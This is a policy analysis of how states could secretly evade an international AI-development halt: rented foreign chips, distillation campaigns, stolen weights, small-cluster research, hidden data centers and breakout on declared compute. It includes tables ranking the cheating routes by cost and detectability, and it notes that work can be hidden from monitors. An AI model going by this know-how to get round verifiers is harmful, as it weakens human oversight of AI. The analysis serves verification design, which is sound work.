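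Even a verifier who finds the run may struggle to prove who ordered it. The host can say it was deceived, and the state behind the front company can deny any connection. Records of the payments and of where the finished model was sent would be the best evidence, so the host would need to keep them long enough for a verifier to use them.

### The catalog entry

The example is a state that rents foreign chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

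| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule broken | The MIRI draft's ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, if the state or a company under its control orders the run |
| Type of cheater | A state with companies that already rent abroad; a private company could use the same method |
| Steps | Set up or use an intermediary; rent the chips; train under a false description; download the model |
| Needs | Money, plausible front companies and a host that doesn't look closely; no chips or buildings of its own |
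| Cost | About $200 million at late-November 2026 prices; much more if the host insists on a contract of several years; no estimate for the cost of concealment |
| Traces | Contracts, deposits and payments; ownership records; logins; job records; transfers between providers; the download of the model |
| Detectability | No published probability. Most known deals were legal, so they don't show how often investigators would find hidden ones |
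| Payoff | The full run in 29 days on 100,000 H100e at one site, or in about a year on 8,000 H100e spread over 11 data centers |
| Confidence | Moderate for the rental cost; low for the amount Chinese companies already rent, with estimates from 670,000 to 9 million H100e; very low for detectability |

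## Could a cheater gain capability without a large training run?

Diverted chips, hidden data centers, disguised jobs and rented computing power all help a cheater complete a large training run. A state could also try to gain capability without such a run, by training a model on a stronger model's outputs, stealing a finished model, or developing algorithms that get more out of the compute it is allowed to use. These methods also take some computing power, but often too little for a verifier who counts chips and operations to notice.

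### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many questions, keeps the best answers and trains the student to produce similar ones. The teacher can also write practice tasks for reinforcement learning or grade the student's attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

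AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, gives an example of how little training this can take. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They had another OpenAI model translate them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. If each example had 2,000 tokens and the model went through them three times, the training took

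6 × 7.2×10¹⁰ × 6.45×10⁷ ≈ 2.8×10¹⁹ FLOP

Sixteen H100s could do that in a little over an hour, using less than 1/300 of the compute at which the MIRI draft requires a developer to report a run.

Distillation works best for skills that show up in text, such as writing code, using software tools and reasoning step by step. AsiaOne reports that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, but can preserve selected skills in a model that costs less to run. The student model learns little about subjects that its training examples don't cover. Anthropic says that safeguards, such as a refusal to help with biological weapons, are unlikely to carry over.

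Nobody has published a good estimate of how much compute distillation saves overall. It saves the most in reinforcement learning, because a teacher model running on someone else's chips could supply most of the attempts. With ten generated tokens for each one used in training, as in the earlier example, generating the attempts takes 77% of the computing. Distillation replaces much less of the initial training on trillions of tokens, but a cheater could skip that stage by starting from a model that is free to download.

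The student also depends on the teacher. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation may have to wait for breakthroughs by others. Under a halt, the best teachers would stop improving, so distillation alone would help a state catch up but probably wouldn't give it a clear lead. Distillation would also let a state fit more capability onto a small number of undeclared chips.

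### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. MiniMax accounted for most of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

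*Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports a later, larger case. Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives a later figure of 151 million exchanges between May and July. The two periods overlap, so the figures cannot be added. Either the campaign grew quickly during the summer or Anthropic found activity that it had missed.

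The table estimates what it would take to train a 72-billion-parameter model once on every exchange, assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange. That token count is a guess, and a developer would probably discard many of the answers.

| Company accused | Exchanges | Training compute | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.3×10²⁰ FLOP | 6 hours |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 2.9×10²¹ FLOP | 5 days |
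| MiniMax | 13 million | 1.1×10²² FLOP | 21 days |
| Alibaba | 151 million | 1.3×10²³ FLOP | 8 months |

Only the Alibaba campaign would produce enough text that training on it would exceed the MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP. Training on the text from the DeepSeek and Moonshot campaigns would stay below even the reporting threshold.

Other American developers have made similar complaints, which the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party summarized in April 2026. OpenAI said most of the hostile distillation it saw appeared to come from China. Google reported one campaign with more than 100,000 prompts and said the attacks on its models did not come only from China.

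The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) also published an advisory in September on distillation by Chinese companies. They name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and believe that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They say distillation considerably shortens development and lowers its cost, but give no figure for either.

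At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to AsiaOne. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments. The same month, China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

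People who know the industry also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The evidence that companies collected model outputs on a large scale is fairly strong, but the evidence that this improved their models is much weaker. Anthropic says it traced accounts to particular researchers, and several American developers describe similar activity. But counts of exchanges measure how much text a company took, not how much its model improved, and none of these reports compares a model trained with the text to one trained without it. The American developers also compete with the companies they accuse. The advisory states that DeepSeek distilled certain models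 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but some of the models it lists, such as GPT-5, came out later.

### When would distillation be a violation?

Distillation breaks an agreement only if the agreement forbids it. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing systems, but breaching a company's terms does not violate a treaty. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional commission that it is uncertain whether American laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage cover distillation.

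The House committee suggests treating distillation as a controlled transfer of technology when the developer uses false credentials, gets around access restrictions or violates the provider's terms. This definition would be hard to use in a treaty, because companies could change what counts as a violation by changing their terms. It also wouldn't cover teacher models that anyone can download. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI gives away. A developer can run such a model on its own chips without creating an account or leaving any record with a provider.

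Negotiators could instead count the teacher's computing toward the student's total. A trillion-parameter teacher uses about two operations per parameter for each token, so generating 300 billion tokens of answers would add 6×10²³ FLOP. A verifier could check this only if it knew where the answers came from. Alternatively, negotiators could ban training on the outputs of any model above a certain capability level. That rule would be simpler to state, but it would forbid much ordinary work, since developers use model outputs in many kinds of training data.

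The company that provides the teacher model is best placed to notice distillation. Anthropic looks for shared payment methods, accounts that act at the same time, and large volumes of similar prompts on a few valuable subjects. At the peak of the alleged Alibaba campaign, accounts averaged roughly 850 exchanges a day each. A project that needs only 5,000 answers would not stand out in this way.

Providers can also make the answers a distiller collects less useful. The three agencies advise providers to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, but report that some Chinese companies already check the quality of answers to detect this. Neither measure helps if the cheating state controls the provider.

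A verifier could compare a finished student model with its suspected teacher. OpenAI told the House committee that DeepSeek's R1 used reasoning structures and phrases consistent with OpenAI's own models. But a state that trained a model in secret would not release it for comparison. Similarities can also arise by accident, because developers collect some AI-written text when they gather data from the internet.

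### Stolen model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of the whole training run, including the effects of data and algorithms that the thief doesn't have. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the thief can use the model immediately, without doing any research.

The thief still needs chips to run the model. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 1,000 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, can hold 1,280 gigabytes, so one copy would fit on the largest undeclared cluster that the MIRI draft permits. At 10% utilization, the cluster could produce

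16 × 9.9×10¹⁴ × 0.1 ÷ (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 800 tokens per second

That is enough for 16 conversations or tasks at 50 tokens per second each. To run 10,000 tasks at that speed, the thief would need about 10,000 H100s. Many large models use only part of their parameters for each token and would need fewer. A small team can therefore use a stolen model for planning, programming or weapons research, but a state that wants to use it throughout its economy or armed forces needs large data centers.

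Armed forces already seek hardware in small quantities. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick report that a Chinese military laboratory requested sixteen H100s in May 2025, the same number as the MIRI limit, for research with DeepSeek and Qwen models of 70 billion and 32 billion parameters.

Improving a stolen model also takes little compute compared with training one. Training a trillion-parameter model on another billion tokens takes about 6×10²¹ FLOP, which is below the MIRI draft's reporting threshold. Ordinary training needs several times as much memory as running the model, so it would not fit on 16 H100s. Methods that adjust only a small share of the parameters need less memory. The thief could use them to add knowledge of a military subject or to remove the model's safeguards.

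How much a thief gains from stealing a model depends on how good its own models are. Lohn estimated in April 2026 that Chinese models had usually been about six months behind the leading American ones, so a Chinese developer that stole the best American model would gain about six months. A state with no advanced developers would gain years. The advantage would last longer under a halt, because nobody could legally train a better model.

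### How likely is a theft?

Lohn thinks the motives for stealing AI systems are mixed but growing. Leading models had begun to find software vulnerabilities that people had missed, and Anthropic had not released its most capable cybersecurity model, Mythos, to the public. A government that wanted to know what Mythos could do would have to steal it. But Lohn thinks China has focused more on cheap and widely available models than on having the most capable one.

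Many AI companies are young, have little experience with espionage, and make money by giving huge numbers of people access to their models. Lohn recommends specific federal security standards because the state laws in California and New York contain only general requirements.

RAND's framework for protecting weights has five security levels, each matched to a more capable class of attacker. RAND's later report on algorithms uses the same structure. Companies could reach the lower levels quickly with ordinary good practice. The two highest levels involve measures such as isolated facilities and government vetting of staff, which companies might need government help to put in place. The levels describe the protection needed against a given attacker, but not the chance that a theft succeeds.

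The chance that a model's weights will be stolen grows with the number of companies that hold a model worth stealing. As an illustration, if ten companies each have a 2% chance per year of losing their weights, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 18% in a year and 64% in five years. Lohn gives examples of how China has acquired foreign expertise, chips and model outputs, but none of stolen weights. Such thefts may be rare, or the victims may not have noticed them.

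A verifier would probably learn of a theft of model weights only from the victim, which may prefer not to disclose it. An agreement could require companies to report thefts and store weights in fewer places. After a theft, the verifier would have to find a file that fits on an ordinary storage drive or a cluster that uses no more electricity than a small business.

### Research on a few chips

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite much the same rate of algorithmic progress as the MIRI draft: between 2012 and 2023, the compute that language models needed for a given performance fell by a factor of nearly three each year. If a state secretly continued its research at that pace while others stopped, it could get the equivalent of 10²⁶ FLOP from a run of 10²⁴ FLOP after about four years:

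ln(100) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years

The run would stay below the MIRI draft's prohibition threshold. The state would still have to either hide the banned techniques from the inspectors who review runs of that size or train on undeclared chips.

Limits on hardware would do little to prevent the research. The MIRI team cites an early study of the computing power used to develop recent AI innovations. About two-thirds of the innovations came from experiments on hardware slower than 16 H100s, and about two-thirds took less than 10²² FLOP. Both thresholds correspond to limits in the MIRI draft, so even perfect enforcement of its chip controls would have blocked only about a third of these innovations.

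The MIRI team warns that this research is early and has many caveats. Counting treats a minor saving the same as a major discovery, so the blocked third could account for more or less than a third of progress. Researchers also tend to publish the experiments that worked, and their papers may leave out the compute they spent on failed ideas. Both problems could make research on a small cluster look more productive than it is.

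The study also doesn't address the need to confirm ideas at scale. A method that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one, and developers usually find out by testing it in larger and larger runs. A state that could experiment only below 10²² FLOP would have many promising ideas but wouldn't know which ones work in larger models. With a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100e, it could run a test ten times that size in about three days.

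### What a stolen idea is worth

A state can also get algorithms from another country's researchers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for the methods and design knowledge that improve AI systems. Unlike stolen weights, which let a thief use one model, an insight can improve every model the thief trains afterward. For example, a developer that learned early how to train models on human feedback could have made all of its later models much more useful.

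An insight is worth much less to a thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though the thief could sell it to a better-equipped state. Insights also lose their value, sometimes within weeks, when others discover the same thing or find something better.

Weights are easier to guard than insights because a company can keep weights on a few secured servers, while insights are spread among code, documents, messages and people's memories. The RAND team consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways insights could leak. The experts considered leaks through people highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to leading intelligence services. Some thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

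Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods that produced them, so a state may get both from one theft. The best-documented case is a theft of files. The House committee reports that a US court convicted a former Google engineer in January 2026 of stealing more than 1,000 files about the company's AI supercomputers while secretly working as an executive at a Chinese startup. It was the first American conviction for economic espionage involving AI. It is hard to judge from one conviction how often such thefts happen, and a conversation between former colleagues would leave even less evidence.

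It would also be hard to prove that a state had stolen an insight, because researchers often reach the same idea independently. If an agreement bans the research itself, where the idea came from matters less than whether the state is using it.

### Watching researchers

Monitoring chips reveals little about algorithmic research, so a verifier would have to watch the people who do it. The MIRI team cites several estimates of their number. The leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some basic technical knowledge.

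A verifier that watches more people will get more false alarms. If monitoring wrongly flags 1% of people each year, it would produce five false alarms among 500 leading researchers but 700 among 70,000 conference attendees. Watching only the leading researchers would be practical, but a state could build a secret team from people outside that group.

The MIRI post guesses that progress would fall to about a third of its current rate if the top 500 researchers stopped working on advanced AI. The compute needed for a given capability would still fall by about 30% a year, and the hundredfold improvement in the earlier example would take about 12.6 years instead of 4.2. That delay would help the verifier a lot, but the estimate is one person's intuition, and new researchers would gain experience in the meantime.

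To check what researchers are doing, the MIRI team suggests placing auditors inside the companies that once developed advanced AI. Each American nuclear power plant has two resident government inspectors in a similar role. Under the agreement, a company like OpenAI would stop building more capable models and work only on products that use existing ones. American and Chinese auditors would confirm this.

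That distinction would be hard to apply. Software built around a model lets the model use tools or work through a task in stages. RAND counts this software as an algorithmic insight because it can make the model more capable, but building it is also a normal part of turning a model into a product. The MIRI team acknowledges that it has no precise definition of restricted research and has not settled on a way to verify the ban.

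Auditors would be most useful against a company that cheats without its government's help. A state could move researchers from a monitored company to a classified laboratory. The auditors might notice that well-known people had left, and the verifier could ask to interview them, but the state could prepare their answers or refuse on security grounds. Informants would again be important, but a team of 20 has fewer potential informants than the staff of a data center.

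### A whitelist of approved techniques

The MIRI draft would use a list of approved techniques to check code instead of people. The list would include all major methods known when the agreement began. For each run above 10²² FLOP, software would probably compare the methods in the developer's code with the list. Any technique not on the list would be evidence of forbidden research, and the developer could not test it at scale on monitored chips.

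This is more practical than judging what researchers intend, because the inspectors have something definite to examine. It would work best for changes to a model's design or training procedure, which have to appear in the code. It would work less well for improvements in data, because a new way of selecting or generating training examples might reach inspectors only as a finished dataset, with nothing to show how the developer made it. Developers could also find better combinations of approved methods.

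The MIRI team suggests that the list could eventually cover all uses of chips, including small experiments. Inspectors would then have to review a huge number of ordinary programs, many containing trade secrets. Hidden chips would remain outside the system either way.

### When AI systems do the research

Controls on experts are based on the assumption that progress depends on a limited number of people. When the MIRI team wrote about verification, it believed human researchers still did most of the work. It warned that monitoring would become harder if that changed, and gave this as a main reason to reach an agreement soon. By late 2026, AI systems were writing most of the leading companies' code and doing a growing share of their research.

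A state with a capable model can replace some of the people it would otherwise have to recruit. By the figures above, 16 H100s running a trillion-parameter model can handle 16 research tasks at once, and 10,000 H100s can handle about 10,000. A secret project might need only a few people to choose its goals and check the results. Fewer people would then be able to inform inspectors, and there would be no obvious absence of leading experts from conferences or their usual employers.

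It is unclear how much research a model could do with so few chips. Its experiments would need some of those chips, and a method that has to work at scale still needs a large test. But the number of experts in a project would no longer indicate how fast it could progress. The verifier would have to pay more attention to what declared chips do during inference and restrict access to models that can do research. Restricting access would come too late if a suitable model were already free to download when the agreement began.

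### The catalog entries

The entry for distillation assumes that the state uses a foreign company's model as the teacher. The entry for theft assumes a trillion-parameter model.

| Field | Distillation | Theft of weights | Algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule broken | None by itself unless the agreement forbids it; the MIRI draft's post-training limit if the training exceeds 10²³ FLOP | An agreement would need a rule against theft; running the model on 16 H100s stays within the draft's cluster limit | The MIRI draft's ban on research that makes AI more capable or efficient |
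| Type of cheater | A state or company that is behind the leaders | A state with a strong intelligence service; possibly an insider | A state with skilled researchers or a capable model; a company on a smaller scale |
| Steps | Get access to a teacher; collect and select answers; train the student | Copy the weights; install them on suitable chips; adapt the model | Develop or steal ideas; test them on few chips; confirm them at scale |
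| Needs | An existing model to improve; access to a teacher; a small cluster | A way into the developer's systems or a cooperative employee; about 16 H100s for one copy | A small team and a small cluster; more chips for confirmation |
| Cost | About $3 million for 300 billion tokens at an assumed $10 per million; no estimate for concealment | About $500,000 for the chips at 2025 prices; no estimate for the theft | No estimate; much less for chips than a large training run |
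| Traces | Many similar prompts; linked accounts and payments; similarities between the models | Signs of an intrusion; unusual data transfers; informants | Unapproved methods in code; missing experts; leaks; unexpectedly capable models |
| Detectability | No published probability. Providers have caught large campaigns; very low for small ones or a downloaded teacher | No published probability. Depends mainly on the victim; very low once the thief has the file | No published probability. Low for small experiments; higher for large tests on declared chips |
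| Payoff | Selected skills close to the teacher's level; perhaps 77% less computing in reinforcement learning | The full model at once; about six months for a Chinese developer, based on the gap in April 2026 | Nearly three times less compute each year at the past rate; a hundredfold gain in 4.2 years, or 12.6 at a third of that rate |
| Confidence | High that it happens on a large scale; low for its effect on capability | High for the chips needed to run a copy; very low for the chance of success | Moderate that small clusters are enough for many ideas; low for the rate a secret team could sustain |

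## How far could a covert project get by combining routes?

Catalog entries for single routes can mislead because no single route gives a state everything it needs. A covert project needs uncounted chips, a hidden site to run them in, staff, and good algorithms. A state can combine routes to get all of these, but each route it adds leaves its own traces.

For example, with 10,000 uncounted chips, a state could run a stolen model on about 10,000 tasks at once instead of 16. But a project that began with a few thieves would then involve chip sellers, electricians and technicians, any of whom might reveal it. An analyst who read only the entry on theft would underestimate both what the state could gain and its risk of being caught.

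Some detection methods work against several parts of a project. Scher and Thiergart list spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as ways to expose secret AI development, data centers and chip production alike. They think states could start using these methods within a year. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programs and checks on who has held each chip to work even if a state splits its project among small clusters.

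### The covert project in Plan A

Plan A, the policy scenario in *AI 2040* (July 2026), contains the most detailed analysis of a combined project. It was published by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. As Gan summarizes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Without the deal, developers in the scenario would have built superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, in 2030.

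80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, describes the kind of cheating that most concerned the team, in which the Chinese Communist Party builds a data center under a hydroelectric power station and fills it with smuggled chips. The station would provide electricity and an excuse for heavy construction, and the river could carry away the heat. The state would still need other ways to get the chips and recruit the staff.

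The team's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal and did it competently. This is an 80% interval, and it assumes that the United States also enforces the deal competently. Even without such evidence, American officials might still strongly suspect that chips were missing.

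In the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100e, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, according to the AI Futures Project. Other accounts of the plan give different numbers, mostly because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Equivalent, if the world has 200 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1.4% | Chips diverted without unambiguous evidence | 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e |
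| 500,000 H100e | The covert project in the scenario | 0.25% |
| 1.5 million H100e | The median estimate before accounting for detection | 0.75% |
| 1.5% | Existing chips that the two governments fail to track down | 3 million H100e |
| About 1% | Useful compute outside large data centers | 2 million H100e |

The 1.5% figure comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the plan. The figure is for a state that has hidden as much as it could, so it belongs near the top of the 80% interval. It should not be confused with the figure of 1.5 million H100e, which is half as large. The 1% that Kokotajlo mentions includes laptops and small companies' servers, which no single project could easily collect.

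A project with 500,000 H100e is larger than other researchers consider easy to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities without active concealment are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100e, but that verifiers cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000. The project would need five sites at the top of that range or one with unusually good cover. With hardware like that at Colossus 2, it would draw about 550 MW including cooling. Scher and Thiergart cite a trend of chips' computing per watt growing by a factor of 1.6 each year. If that continued for three more years, the project would need only about 135 MW with the newest chips, but far more with older or Chinese ones.

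### Why it might take more than a decade

The AI Futures Project expects a covert project to make slow progress because it has so little compute. A reader calculated that the covert project in the scenario would not match top human experts in every field until around 2043, and would reach superintelligence around 2044. They asked why it would need more than ten years for work that the leading companies were about to finish in one. The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress, and that about half of the world's 200 million H100 equivalents were being used for AI research when the deal began.

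A rough calculation reproduces the result. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team comments that a covert project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal. The team also estimates that ten times as much compute makes the final stage of AI development about five times as fast. If the same relationship holds for smaller amounts, a project with R times less compute is slower by a factor of

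5^(log₁₀ R) ≈ R^0.7

For R = 30, this factor is about 11, so one year of work would take 11 years. In Gan's model, research speed grows with the square root of compute, a weaker relationship that gives a factor of only 5.5. The table applies both relationships to different amounts of hidden compute. Its figures rest on the assumption that the 30-fold gap refers to the project with 500,000 H100e, which implies that the leading company had 15 million.

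| Hidden compute | Time for one year of the leader's work, AI Futures Project's relationship | Same, Gan's relationship |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 H100e | 20 years | 9 years |
| 500,000 H100e | 11 years | 5.5 years |
| 1.5 million H100e | 5 years | 3 years |
| 2.8 million H100e | 3 years | 2.3 years |

The estimate of over a decade therefore depends on the project being near the low end of the team's interval. Astral Codex Ten reports "somewhere north of a decade" for a project with the full 1.5%, but this calculation gives about three years for that amount. The team's model is more detailed, so the discrepancy doesn't prove an error, but a reader would need to check the model before combining the largest estimate of hidden compute with the longest estimate of the delay.

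Chip failures would slow the project further. If 5% of the chips failed each year and the state couldn't replace them, the project would take about 14 years instead of 11. At the Titan supercomputer's 28% failure rate, the chips would wear out after completing about 40% of the work. Failures would matter much less if the state wanted only one large training run.

The team member who gave the 30-fold figure estimated about a 10% chance that a covert project would match top experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously degrade by then. Both numbers are judgments, but they suggest much more concern about the agreement collapsing than about a secret project succeeding.

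### What if better algorithms leak?

A covert project can make up for some of its missing chips by copying better methods. Plan A would make this easy, because it requires companies to publish their AI research. Plan A tries to limit the damage by restricting new algorithms and letting AI improve mainly through more compute, since a covert project can't get chips from published research. Plan A adds that some methods spread poorly, such as those that work only at large scale or depend on particular hardware.

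The estimate is very sensitive to this assumption. Suppose leaked methods multiply what the project can do with its chips by g each year, and treat this gain as if it were extra compute. The time needed is then

years = ln(1 + 10.8k) ÷ k, where k = 0.7 × ln(g)

If g is 1.1, the project needs about 8 years instead of 11. At 1.5, the rate Parshall used for an agreement restricting research, it needs about 5 years. At 3, roughly the past rate of algorithmic progress, it needs about 3 years. So a few years of moderately successful copying could save the project more time than tripling its chips.

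Gan's model gives one reason to expect less leakage if everyone really stops. A country six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas, but it has fewer left to copy as it catches up with a leader that has halted, so closing the six-month gap takes 12 months. Under Plan A, however, the permitted level of capability keeps rising until 2035, so there would be new ideas to copy for years.

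A commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than half, because companies would disguise new methods and officials would have too many other disputes to settle. At half the past rate, g would be about 1.7 and the covert project would need a little over 4 years. Another commenter said that a member of the AI Futures Project team has accepted that regulation would have to do most of the slowing, because publication alone wouldn't discourage research enough.

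The 11-year figure excludes leaked improvements, so it is probably too long for a plan that makes companies publish their research. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence services have deeply penetrated the American AI companies, which would give a covert project unpublished methods as well.

Kokotajlo has a different reply to people who think a small project could succeed quickly. If hidden chips could produce superintelligence in two years, the leading companies could do it in a few months with their much larger data centers. Anyone who fears the covert project should therefore fear an unrestricted race even more. This is a good reason to prefer an agreement to no agreement, but it doesn't make the covert project easier to stop.

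### Using permitted compute for forbidden work

A state that can suddenly use its declared chips to cheat doesn't have to rely on hidden ones. One day on 20 million H100e provides as much computing as 40 days on 500,000. The state could use its declared chips openly, by expelling inspectors, or secretly, by disguising the work.

Plan A would have companies publish live records of what their research data centers are doing. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that monthly visits by auditors would be much weaker, because a company could start forbidden work as soon as the auditors left. Auditors might also accept dangerous training as harmless safety research. Competitors and outside scientists reading the live records would be more likely to notice. But a commenter on the scenario pointed out that a cheater could hide research inside text that looks ordinary to a monitor.

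In Gan's model, the shrinking response window also limits how long countries will stay in an agreement rather than break out. In the main example, both countries would stay voluntarily for up to 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes cooperation unworkable from the start. If the country that is behind has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

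Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years. Gan's numbers suggest that monitoring good enough for the first year may not be good enough in the fifth. They don't show that the plan would fail, because they are illustrative and depend on assumed values for what each country wants.

### The "dry tinder" objection

Tom Davidson develops this concern in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Under Plan A, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while governments restrict what companies may do with it. Davidson compares the data centers to dry tinder stacked near a fire, because developers could use all of them at once if the deal broke down.

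The danger is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems. The team estimates that ten times as much compute makes this five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Companies would also have a stock of published methods that governments had banned as too dangerous, and a cheater could start using them almost immediately. As more companies and countries acquired large data centers, more of them could cheat in this way.

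This could make the pause unstable, because a government that expected a rival to build superintelligence within a week might decide to move first. Davidson considers the added danger small if an unrestricted race would almost certainly end in disaster anyway. It matters much more if development would otherwise have been gradual and fairly safe.

If progress depends strongly on compute, a covert project is slow, but a breakout using stockpiled compute is extremely fast. Under Gan's weaker relationship, the covert project takes about half as long, but the breakout is slower, and the year-long explosion would take about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040. It is inconsistent to dismiss the covert project by assuming the strong relationship and then dismiss the breakout by assuming the weak one.

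The proposal's main safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country could disable the other's new data centers, either because the chips need regular permission codes from the rival or because the data centers are built where the rival could seize them. For example, American data centers might be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, both countries would lose the compute they had added since it began.

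Davidson doubts this would work. Detecting a violation might take days, by which time the cheater could have copied its new models elsewhere. The cheater might also disable the shutdown codes or send troops to defend its data centers. With three or more major powers, a country might have to trust one rival to destroy another's chips.

Davidson is most concerned that governments wouldn't go through with destroying a rival's data centers. Fear of retaliation would discourage the response, whereas in nuclear deterrence it discourages the initial attack. If China destroyed American data centers, the United States would destroy China's. To prevent rapid rebuilding, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the economy. China would lose relative power as well. Davidson calculates that its compute would fall from about half that of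 the United States to about a tenth, because each country keeps some older chips in storage.

Kokotajlo agrees that destroying compute would have an enormous cost but considers that cost necessary. If it were cheap, governments would threaten to do it over ordinary trade disputes. Because it is not, they would do it only to stop something they feared even more, and would otherwise rely on diplomacy. Kokotajlo accepts that a country might not believe the others' threat and go ahead, but argues that the world would still have had several slower years to study the risks.

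That reply is weakest when the danger is unclear. A government would have to sacrifice much of its economy within days on disputed evidence, and if it waited for better evidence, it could act too late. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction automatically, but a false alarm could then destroy two economies.

Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centers and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. This would leave less compute for a breakout, and governments could still allow more data centers later. Kokotajlo calls it a reasonable plan but prefers more compute because nobody can uninvent an algorithm, entirely new methods are more likely to defeat existing safety techniques, and a safe design might need ten times as much compute as an unsafe one.

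Davidson acknowledges that the software plan would help covert projects, because they could steal the new methods. Better security would reduce this problem, and so would favoring methods that work only on very large clusters or on hardware that a covert project doesn't have. The choice between the plans therefore depends partly on which form of cheating a verifier can control better. Software progress is less dangerous if the verifier can find nearly all hidden chips, while growth in compute is less dangerous if it can reliably disable declared data centers.

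The AI Futures Project thinks that 100,000 hidden chips would give a state little advantage under Plan A but might give it a large one under a complete shutdown. A commenter disagreed, arguing that spies would probably find the project, its chips would fail, and the state would still need visible factories to turn a better model into military power. The same commenter described how a state could combine the two forms of cheating under Plan A, by developing a superior model in secret and then seizing permitted compute to run it. One percent of the world's compute in 2033 would be as much as the whole world had in 2030.

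### Ranking the routes for an invented state

The example below compares the routes for a hypothetical state that is six months behind the leading developers and has joined an agreement like the MIRI draft. Detectability here means the chance that other governments get convincing evidence in time to take away the gain. Open use of declared chips is obvious at once, so for that route it means the chance that they respond in time.

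The ranking measures gains, penalties and spending in months. A failed attempt counts as a loss of 12 months, and each $1 billion the state spends counts as a loss of one month. Both values are assumptions. The overall value is the expected gain minus the expected penalty and the cost. "Sourced" also covers figures calculated from sourced ones.

| Route | Cost | Detectability | Payoff | Overall value |
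|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent chips abroad | $0.2 billion, sourced | 40%, assumed | 12 months, assumed | 2.2 |
| Distill a stronger model | $3 million, assumed | 10%, assumed | 3 months, assumed | 1.5 |
| Do secret research on a few chips | $0.1 billion, assumed | 15%, assumed | 3 months, assumed | 0.7 |
| Steal model weights | $0.5 million for chips, sourced; theft not included | 30%, assumed | 6 months, sourced | 0.6 |
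| Hide 100,000 H100e at 20 sites | $3.1 billion, partly assumed | 40%, assumed | 12 months, assumed | −0.7 |
| Openly use all declared chips | None, assumed | 70%, assumed | 24 months, assumed | −1.2 |
| Hide 100,000 H100e at one site | $2.8 billion, sourced | 50%, assumed | 12 months, assumed | −2.8 |
| Disguise a run on declared chips | $0.4 billion, sourced | 60%, assumed | 12 months, assumed | −2.8 |

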